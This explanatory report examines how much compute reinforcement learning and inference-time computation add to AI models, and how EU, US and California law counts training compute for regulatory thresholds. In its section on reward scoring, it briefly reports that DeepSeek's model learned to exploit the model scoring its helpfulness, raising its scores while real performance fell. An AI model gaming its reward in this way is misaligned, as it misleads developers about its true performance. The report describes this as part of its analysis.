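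xAI may have got there first. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, ten months after o1, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. If that's right, and if Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations for the whole model is also right, each stage took about 2.5 × 10^26. The split is less certain than the chart makes it look, since reinforcement learning's share of the operations would be smaller if xAI was comparing chip-hours.

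Reinforcement learning's share of training compute varies widely across disclosures from 2026. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use, measured the full process of building a family of language models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 17 percent of the total, not counting the compute used to generate training data in advance. For the reasoning models, it used more compute than any other part of post-training, and most of its chip-hours went into generating the model's attempts at tasks.

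Cursor went much further with Composer 1.5, a model that writes and edits software. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company used twenty times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training. Cursor didn't give either compute figure, so the post-training run could have been very large, or fairly modest on a small base model.

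A model can reason well even if little of its own training compute went to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training its base model, yet it scored about as well as R1 and o1. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01 percent and also did well. Both companies had first trained their models on worked solutions from other reasoning models, R1 in Nvidia's case and o3-mini in Microsoft's. Much of the reinforcement learning that helped the two models had therefore taken place in other developers' training runs.

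| Model | Amount of reinforcement learning | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% of pre-training operations | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% of the base model's pre-training operations | Epoch AI's estimate, from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.8% of pre-training chip-hours; probably 0.5–2% of operations | DeepSeek's chip-hours; operations calculated above |
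| OpenAI o1 | Under 10% of pre-training operations | Epoch AI's guess |
| Models in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* | 17% of all chip-hours | Measured by the developers |
| Grok 4 | About equal to pre-training | xAI's launch chart |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training exceeds pre-training | Cursor's statement, without figures |

Even the highest of these shares makes little difference to a count of total operations. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, including it doubles the total. Training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a doubling equals around five months of growth. A rule that counted only pre-training would lag by that much. Including reinforcement learning would fix the lag, but not the problem with R1, where very little compute produced a very large improvement.

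### Where the curves flatten

Pre-training has well-tested scaling laws, but until late 2025 reinforcement learning had nothing comparable. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for one, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and math problems. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of new problems the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

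When B is about 2, close to the value for the researchers' best method, a model achieves 1 percent of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50 percent at C_mid and 99 percent at ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase would add almost nothing. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, the model's actual results stayed close to it.

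The ceiling, though, depends on the model, the problems and the training method. With one common method, doing the calculations in the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing longer attempts also raised it, but slowed early progress. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer that reaches a ceiling can therefore often find a higher one, but the same number of operations can produce quite different results depending on how the developer uses them.

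Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score answers. DeepSeek found that its model learned to exploit the model that scored helpfulness, so its scores rose while its performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek used that kind of score only for the last 400 steps of R1's training. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, so R1 improved only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI says that developers could also run short of suitable problems, and that it isn't clear how well the gains carry over to fields without definite answers.

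The same amount of reinforcement learning may add a lot to one of the dangerous abilities that governments had in mind and little to another. A program can test whether an attack on a computer system works, so a model can practice cyberattacks thousands of times and get a clear result each time. It's much harder to score advice given to an amateur in a biology laboratory.

### Is reinforcement learning efficient or not?

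Epoch AI argues that reasoning training improves a model's abilities far more per operation than further pre-training does. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has argued almost the opposite, starting with *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Part of Ord's argument is that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pre-training, every token of text provides a correction, but in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning therefore provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

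The other part uses OpenAI's charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in thinking time took the model from about 20 to 80 percent on AIME, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning took it only from 33 to 66 percent. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning would have to grow about 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in thinking time. (A straight line through those numbers gives a figure closer to 4,000.)

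Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* separates the benefit of the training itself from the benefit of the longer reasoning it makes possible. In one of its comparisons, Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet did only slightly better than the model it probably came from when both wrote answers of the same length. Most of its advantage came from writing answers about thirty times as long. On this view, a developer gets a small part of the improvement from training alone and has to spend more compute to get the rest each time someone uses the model.

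Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to these arguments by agreeing that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain, but points out that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they couldn't have done before with any amount of thinking. The 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Methods have also improved. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. Those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, so they don't establish how fast the largest models improve.

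Most of the conflict disappears once the starting amount of reinforcement learning is clear. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9 percent, and on o1's curve that would add about 16 points on AIME. If reinforcement learning already takes 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. If the curve stays straight, the gain is the same 16 points, but it takes 100 times as much extra compute.

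Epoch AI's claim fits the first case, and o1 and R1 were both examples of it. Ord's claim fits the second, which Grok 4 may already have reached. Epoch allowed for this in 2025, when it warned that highly capable models could appear far below the thresholds, but only if the high returns continued at larger scales. Ord accepts that the early gains took little compute. It is still disputed how quickly better methods and new kinds of problems can offset the falling returns, and the public data are too limited to settle it.

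However, a company with a good pre-trained model can now repeat the cheap early gains, adding strong reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of chip time, as DeepSeek did. The falling returns that Ord describes make it harder to go beyond the current leaders, but not to catch up with where they were a year or two ago.

### Has pre-training stopped growing?

For a while, increasing pre-training compute seemed to have stopped bringing large improvements. Ord notes that OpenAI increased it about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 and soon retired. Transformer reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

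GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop between successive GPT models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the decision with a rough calculation. Language models had usually received about a hundred times as much pre-training as post-training. The new reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. A model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would then need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. These numbers are illustrative, and the real saving varies from one test to another.

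OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that this would have taken too long, because experiments on large models are slow and competitors were gaining ground. So the company did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the pre-trained model behind GPT-4o was probably also the basis for o3 and then GPT-5.1. If so, OpenAI's flagship models improved for about a year and a half with hardly any new pre-training.

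In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL environments and RL for science* still described the leading companies as focused mainly on increasing reinforcement learning, while also refining pre-training. But Epoch AI had expected the pause in the growth of total training compute to be short. Once post-training uses a large share of training compute, increasing it further requires more compute in total, and companies were building enormous new data centers. Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though such forecasts are hard to check because the leading companies rarely publish the figures.

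Signs from 2026 suggest that pre-trained models are getting larger again. Anthropic initially charged five times as much per token for Mythos as for Opus 4.7, as one would expect if Mythos were much larger. Prices also depend on demand and chip supply, so this is weak evidence about size and even weaker evidence about training compute. The LessWrong analysis projects that pre-training will keep growing into the 2030s, with a 2031 model using eleven times as many operations as a 2028 one.

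Experiments give a better reason to think that developers will return to pre-training. Shen and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Because the models were small, with at most a billion parameters, the researchers could try 36 combinations of the two stages and find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between them. When total compute was small, nearly all of it should go to pre-training. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5 to 32 percent for a model with 20 million parameters.

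Better pre-training also made reinforcement learning more productive. Models pre-trained on more games started from a higher level and then improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Chess puzzles are very different from the work of a commercial model, and the exact percentages probably won't carry over. Still, the results suggest that the two kinds of training work best together, and that a company with much more compute should increase both.

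Pre-training and reinforcement learning also improved the chess models in different ways. Reinforcement learning made a model much more likely to solve a puzzle on its first try. Except in the smallest models, it did little to raise the chance that at least one of sixteen tries would succeed, and more pre-training often raised that chance more. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

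## Can more computation at the time of use make up for less training?

People can get better results from a trained model by using more computation on each task. They can let it reason for longer, ask for a hundred answers and keep the best, or leave it working for days with software tools. None of this adds to the compute used to train the model. If enough of it could raise a model trained with 10^24 operations to the level of one trained with 10^27, a threshold between the two would separate models that can do much the same things. Whether that can happen depends on how much extra computation it takes to replace a given amount of training, and on how far a model can improve before extra computation stops helping.

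### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to add computation at the time of use is to have the model reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can build on earlier steps and go back when it finds a mistake. The computation required rises with the length of the text. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 4 × 10^13 operations for a 500-token answer and about 2 × 10^15 for 30,000 tokens of reasoning. Reinforcement learning is largely why longer reasoning improves answers enough to justify the extra computation.

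A user can also ask for many attempts at the same problem and then select one. The user can test each attempt with a program, score them with a second model, or take the most common answer. The attempts can run at the same time, so a hundred needn't take longer than one, but they use a hundred times as much compute.

In search, the software generates a solution step by step, estimates which partial solutions look promising, and spends most of its computation on those. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played the board game Go this way, running its neural network thousands of times to choose each move. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the final version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. The same trained network could play like a professional or far better than any human, depending on how much computation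 it used for each move.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Engineers call the surrounding software a scaffold. When the record of the work becomes too long for the model to process at once, many scaffolds have the model write a summary and continue from that, so an agent can keep working for millions of tokens.

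All of these methods start from a very small amount of compute. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson noted that one step of use (one generated token, for a language model) usually takes close to the square root of the compute used for training. GPT-3, for example, would have to generate about a trillion tokens to match the compute used to train it.

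A user can multiply the computation for one task many thousands of times and still use only a tiny fraction of what training took. But a company that serves millions of people can't do that for all of them. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much computation costs $100. A company could afford that for a few important problems, but not for every answer from a free chatbot.

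### Why it helps to be able to check the answer

Suppose a model writes a correct program on only 1 percent of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

1 − 0.99^k.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of writing a correct program on each attempt, the chance of getting at least one correct program is 63 percent with 100 attempts and over 99 percent with 500. A user with good tests for the program will therefore almost always end up with one that works after 500 attempts. Without tests, the user needs some other way to find the about five correct programs among the 500. Taking a vote works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

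The calculation also assumes that the model has some chance of success on every attempt. If it lacks a necessary fact or skill, that chance may be zero, in which case more attempts won't help.

Villalobos and Atkinson found this contrast in data from two older systems. When any correct attempt counted, AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, kept solving more problems as it produced more attempts. When it could submit only ten, the gains eventually stopped because it didn't always choose correct ones. With Minerva, a model for mathematics, the gains leveled off even when any correct attempt counted.

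*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing a simplified model mathematically. Extra computation helps more at the time of use than in training when there is a good way to score candidate answers and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

A more recent experiment directly measured the value of checking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models could submit an answer, revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

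On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, repeated submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 points without it. The 25-point gain overstates what a user could get in practice, because real research questions have no answer key. Such feedback is more realistic in programming, where a user can run the code. The 9-point gain is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

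On HealthBench, which scores medical advice against criteria written by doctors, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. They often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The researchers caution that a different scaffold or grading method might have given different results.

This matters for the dangers lawmakers had in mind. Ord suggests that someone who wants a model's best performance on a few tasks, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons, could benefit from a great deal of computation. That person could afford it. But it is harder to check whether such information is correct than whether a cyberattack works, so the gains from extra computation may be much smaller, as may those from reinforcement learning.

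### What o3 gained from 172 times more compute

OpenAI's o3 was one of the first public demonstrations of how much a model could improve with more computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, tested an early version on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how a few colored grids were transformed and does the same to a new one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for the same 100 puzzles at two settings.

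| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

The larger budget used about 172 times as much compute and cut the failures roughly in half. The score rose by about 5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle to solve the same kind of problem. The dollar figures for the model are based on the price of a later model, o3-pro, so they are only a rough guide to what the test cost OpenAI.

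The result depended heavily on how OpenAI had trained the model. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent, and ARC Prize argued that nobody could have reached o3's scores by giving GPT-4 more computation. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles. Even with the larger amount of computation, o3 failed to solve about 9 percent of the puzzles in a separate public set, including some that people find easy.

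Costs like these tend to fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops about five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a $4,560 result would cost less than $50 after two or three years. But much of the decline comes from better models, so the old model may not become that cheap to run.

### The estimate from 2023

Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson collected results for several methods of shifting compute between training and use, and looked for combinations that gave the same performance. For most language tasks, they expected that a developer could train a model with about a tenth of the compute if each use of the model took 10 to 100 times more.

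They thought developers could save more training computation on some tasks. For problems that needed step-by-step reasoning or broke down into easier parts, two to three extra orders of magnitude of computation at the time of use might save about two orders of magnitude in training. For tasks where a computer could check answers with little computation, such as programming and formal proofs, five to six extra orders of magnitude might save three to four.

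Their own experiments used AlphaZero, a game-playing system, to play the board game Hex. They trained networks of different sizes and varied how many positions each one examined before a move. For weak players, making up for a tenfold cut in training took about 40 times more computation per move. For strong players, 13 times more computation per move made up for a 40-fold cut. Close to perfect play, the exchange stopped working because a player needed both a well-trained network and a lot of search.

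The largest estimated savings were the least certain. The estimate for tasks with easily checked answers extrapolated the AlphaCode results to about twice the range of the data, and the paper predicted that the gains would eventually run out. It also predicted that combining methods would usually save less than the sum of their separate savings. Epoch AI's later essay *Train once, deploy many* repeats that computation at the time of use can replace training only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

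Two newer studies compare training with computation at the time of use by counting the operations each requires. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), by researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo, stops training early and compensates with methods such as repeated sampling when the model is used. In the best case, a partly trained model matched the finished one with 92 percent less training compute, a reduction of about one order of magnitude.

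*Scale or Reason?* (2025) found the opposite in most of its comparisons. It tested small models trained to imitate long reasoning against larger models trained to give ordinary answers. On general multiple-choice tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model without the long reasoning needed only a fifth of the training compute to match a 3-billion-parameter model with it. The studies' results probably differ partly because the tasks differ and the models use the extra tokens differently.

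### Ord's argument: 10^24 to 10^27

Ord applied these estimates to compute thresholds in February 2025, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He suggested a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of computation at the time of use.

If a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, uses 10,000 times its usual computation on a task, that increase of four orders of magnitude counts as 2.8 orders of magnitude of pre-training. The model should then perform about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 operations, or about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. On that reasoning, a model well below the European threshold could match one well above the old American threshold.

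Ord expected this to happen first on a few important tasks, where someone could afford to use 100,000 times the normal amount of computation. He also thought OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3 and writes long reports from online sources, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations. That was a guess, since nobody has built two otherwise identical systems to compare.

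Ord's main caveat is that with many methods, performance reaches a plateau that no amount of extra computation can raise, and getting past it takes substantial research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more computation might be unable to use most of it. As evidence that the plateaus were moving, he noted that o3 had made good use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But o3 was also better trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much either model could improve with more computation alone.

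In his February essay, Ord described a threat to "break this entire approach" of compute thresholds. But by October he had concluded that greater use of test-time compute complicates the approach without necessarily being a reason to abandon it. The most heavily trained models can also use more test-time compute, so they will probably remain the most capable.

### Testing the argument on public data

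In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked Ord's argument against benchmark results during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Such a ban would achieve much less if people could make models below the limit perform like models trained with a thousand times more compute.

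Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, supplied the test scores and the number of tokens that models generated to get them. Epoch AI supplied the training compute figures, which are estimates for most closed models. Ruiloba Portilla looked mainly at four tests: Humanity's Last Exam and one test each on graduate-level science, competition mathematics and long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by number of tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band, then repeated this for models with similar training compute and for models released in the same half-year.

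In every half-year studied, scores rose as models used more tokens and then flattened. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could also use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. But the rate at which extra tokens improved scores showed no steady trend. Models with more training compute did better at every token budget, so the best results required both heavy training and long answers.

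To estimate how much computation at use can replace training, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens models needed to score 70 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. The essay describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more computation at use for each order of magnitude saved in training, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate.

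The essay also compares gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute. It scored higher at every setting, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. But on tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more.

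### Problems with the exchange rate

The figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude doesn't match the token counts. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives about 14, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 would be a factor of 25.

When a smaller model writes more tokens to make up for less training, the number of operations also rises by less than the number of tokens, because the smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If per-token compute follows the square-root rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about a third as many operations per token, so writing 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations. The difference is smaller for the gpt-oss models, which have 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters. At that ratio, 14 times as many tokens would take about 10 times as many operations.

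The comparison also combines models from different years and companies. More heavily trained models tend to be newer, so some of their advantage probably comes from better data and methods. Each band contains different models, so the flattening curves don't show what would happen if a single model wrote ten times as much. Some models may write very long answers because their developers trained them badly. Scores on any test must also flatten as they approach 100 percent.

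The token counts appear to be totals for a whole test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each total covers one pass through them, the less-trained models wrote about 8,000 tokens per question and the more-trained ones about 560. An answer of 560 tokens contains little extended reasoning. The comparison may therefore be partly between models trained to reason at length and models that weren't. If so, reinforcement learning supplied some of the gain that the essay attributes to extra tokens.

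The gpt-oss comparison avoids several of these problems, because the same company released both models on the same day. It supports a narrower conclusion, that extra computation at use helped the smaller model catch up mainly on easier tests. On most of the harder tests, the larger model gained more from extra tokens, so the gap widened as both wrote more. This contradicts part of the essay's discussion, which describes computation at use as replacing training most effectively on hard, long tasks. Each slope comes from only two settings, low and high effort, so the exact ratios aren't reliable.

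### The exchange rate is not the main disagreement

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the results weaken Ord's argument, yet the two use nearly the same exchange rate. If each order of magnitude of training computation takes 1.4 orders of magnitude at the time of use to replace, then replacing three takes 4.2, or about 16,000 times as much computation at use, compared with 10,000 times in Ord's example. The table gives the same calculation for each estimate.

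| Estimate | Extra computation at use for a tenfold saving in training | For a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's example | 22 times | 10,000 times |
| Forethought essay's 0.7 rule | 27 times | 19,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 25 times | 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts on GPQA | 14 times | 3,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheaply checked tasks | 50 to 100 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

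The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different baselines. Ord measures the increase from the smaller model's own normal use, and so does a ratio of tokens, as long as both models would normally write about the same amount. Villalobos and Atkinson compare the smaller model's computation with the larger model's, which would matter more to someone choosing between the two. If the square-root rule held across all three orders of magnitude, each of the smaller model's tokens would take about a thirtieth as many operations as each of the larger model's, so 3,000 times as many tokens would take only about 100 times as much compute.

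But the GPQA data don't show that the exchange continues that far. They cover only one order of magnitude of training compute and a score of 70 percent, about what DeepSeek-R1 achieved in January 2025. Extending the exchange to three orders requires assuming that a model trained with 10^24 operations can reach the scores of a 10^27 model at all. Ruiloba Portilla doubts this because scores flattened in every period. Ord accepts that scores may plateau, but expects developers to keep finding ways around the plateaus. They disagree mainly about how high a lightly trained model can score, and much less about how much computation it would need to get there.

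METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, discusses measuring the least spending with which a model reaches a chosen score, which keeps the two questions separate. If the model can never reach that score, no such amount exists and an exchange rate is meaningless. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis also leaves out repeated attempts with a selection step, the method that Villalobos and Atkinson expected to save the most training.

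### How far agents improve with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues provide better evidence about limits because they gave the same models increasing amounts of computation. They raised the token budgets to between 5 million and 30 million per attempt on the five main tests, and ran each task ten times with each model. The table shows the average improvement from raising the budget above what testers usually allow, or above the top of the range where testers use a range of budgets.

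| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget | Gain in percentage points | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
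| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the new budget was only slightly larger than the old one. The gain on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the test used only 12 problems. On that test, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones.

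Agents showed the clearest continuing gains in cybersecurity. AISI gave ten models 71 tasks that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens.

AISI also estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, measured by the time a skilled human would take, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The best recent models managed tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Governments might use this figure to judge how dangerous a model is, and the larger budget raised it sevenfold. For one somewhat less capable model, the same increase in tokens raised it from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

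In one of AISI's tests, a model did get stuck. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues report results for five models with up to 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, made limited progress before additional tokens stopped helping. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, also leveled off, but only after completing most of the steps. No model finished the attack with less than 30 million tokens.

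Newer models also gained less from splitting a budget into ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, even though one correct attempt out of the ten was enough. They had become better at finding and fixing their own mistakes, and shorter attempts limited how much of this they could do.

These results support Ruiloba Portilla's view that a model's training limits what it can gain from more computation at the time of use, and Ord's expectation that the limits will keep rising. They don't isolate the effect of training compute, because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published how much they used for these models, and the newer models also had better data and methods, and probably more reinforcement learning. A model trained by 2026 methods with only 10^24 operations might have a much higher limit than an older model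 trained with ten times as many.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that people also use more computation because they are giving models bigger jobs. This extra computation doesn't replace training, just as the extra weeks a human engineer needs for a bigger project don't replace education. AISI's data fit this explanation. Agents use thousands of tokens on a job that a person could do in a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's.

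The largest budgets so far come from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program, so it can check its own version against it at every stage. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks the job would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks without AI. One attempt at another program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

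Epoch AI's leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per attempt. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported in June that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56 percent. The pre-training data may have included some of the original programs, which could have helped the models. Still, the models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed to rebuild others that did.

MirrorCode is nearly ideal for an agent with a large token budget, because the original program shows exactly how the copy should behave in every case. Yet even with billions of tokens, the best model failed to completely solve many of the programs.

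### Turning extra use back into training

A developer may be able to raise a model's limit by training it on what it produces when given a lot of computation. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero. The network played 25,000 games against itself using search, which made it much stronger than it was without search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves it had chosen with search. The improved network played another 25,000 games with search, and the cycle continued for 29 million games.

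After training, the network could find many of the better moves without the extra computation used for search. If the same cycle worked for language models, a company could use a lot of computation for long reasoning during development and then sell a model that gives equally good answers with little computation.

Ord is unsure that the method would work outside games. The gains might run out after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model, and in October 2025 he knew of no company that had used it successfully with a language model. Ruiloba Portilla considers the method a more serious challenge to compute thresholds than using more computation to run a finished model. Cheaper reasoning makes training data cheaper to produce, and the cost of running a standard set of AI tests at a given level of performance has been falling about 73-fold a year, although the estimate varies enormously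 with the level chosen. The public data can't show whether companies are already using their models this way.

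## Which computation counts when a law says "training"?

When a developer has a model write out long solutions and then trains a new model on them, writing the solutions may take more computation than the training. Whether that computation counts toward a legal threshold depends on how the law defines training. Executive Order 14110 didn't settle the question. The EU AI Act counts the computation used to generate data and to fine-tune, while a 2025 California law mentions reinforcement learning but not generated data. These differences can change whether a model meets a threshold, but only if it is already close.

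### What the laws include

The executive order covered any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations, but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 kept the order's threshold and definition of a covered model. Epoch AI read the order as adding pre-training and post-training together and leaving out synthetic data (training data generated by a model). That reading is reasonable, though the order's wording doesn't require it.

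The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, includes all methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment." Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The recital doesn't name reinforcement learning, but developers use it to enhance capabilities, so it clearly counts.

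The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the recital. As a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including every parameter update and the generation of any training data that isn't publicly accessible. They can leave out safety tests and other evaluations, exploratory research, and the training of certain helper models. The Commission expects this list to change as methods do. For models outside the systemic-risk category, it counts only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. A model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose if this narrower count is above 10^23 floating-point operations.

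These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and according to its *General FAQ*, it enforces the rules with fines from August 2, 2026.

California's SB 53 (2025) settles a question the executive order left open by counting both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward its threshold. That threshold is also 10^26 operations, though the law's heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue as well. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Generating data for a fine-tuning run is arguably part of the computing for that run, but a court might disagree.

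California counts both integer and floating-point operations, while the European definition covers only floating-point ones. The difference could matter if developers adopt designs such as BitNet, which replaces most of a model's multiplications with much simpler operations. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check.

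### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission gives a formula for the hardware-based method, which estimates the count from a developer's chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 operations.

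Erben and colleagues found that estimates from the parameter-based method, the rule of six, differed from hardware-based estimates by an average factor of 1.4.

Some of the difference comes from utilization, which is usually between 20 and 60 percent in language model training. In the Commission's example, that range gives totals from 2.6 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^23. A developer can measure its own utilization, but an outsider has to guess. Peak speed also depends on the number format, so a developer that uses more than one format needs to know when it used each.

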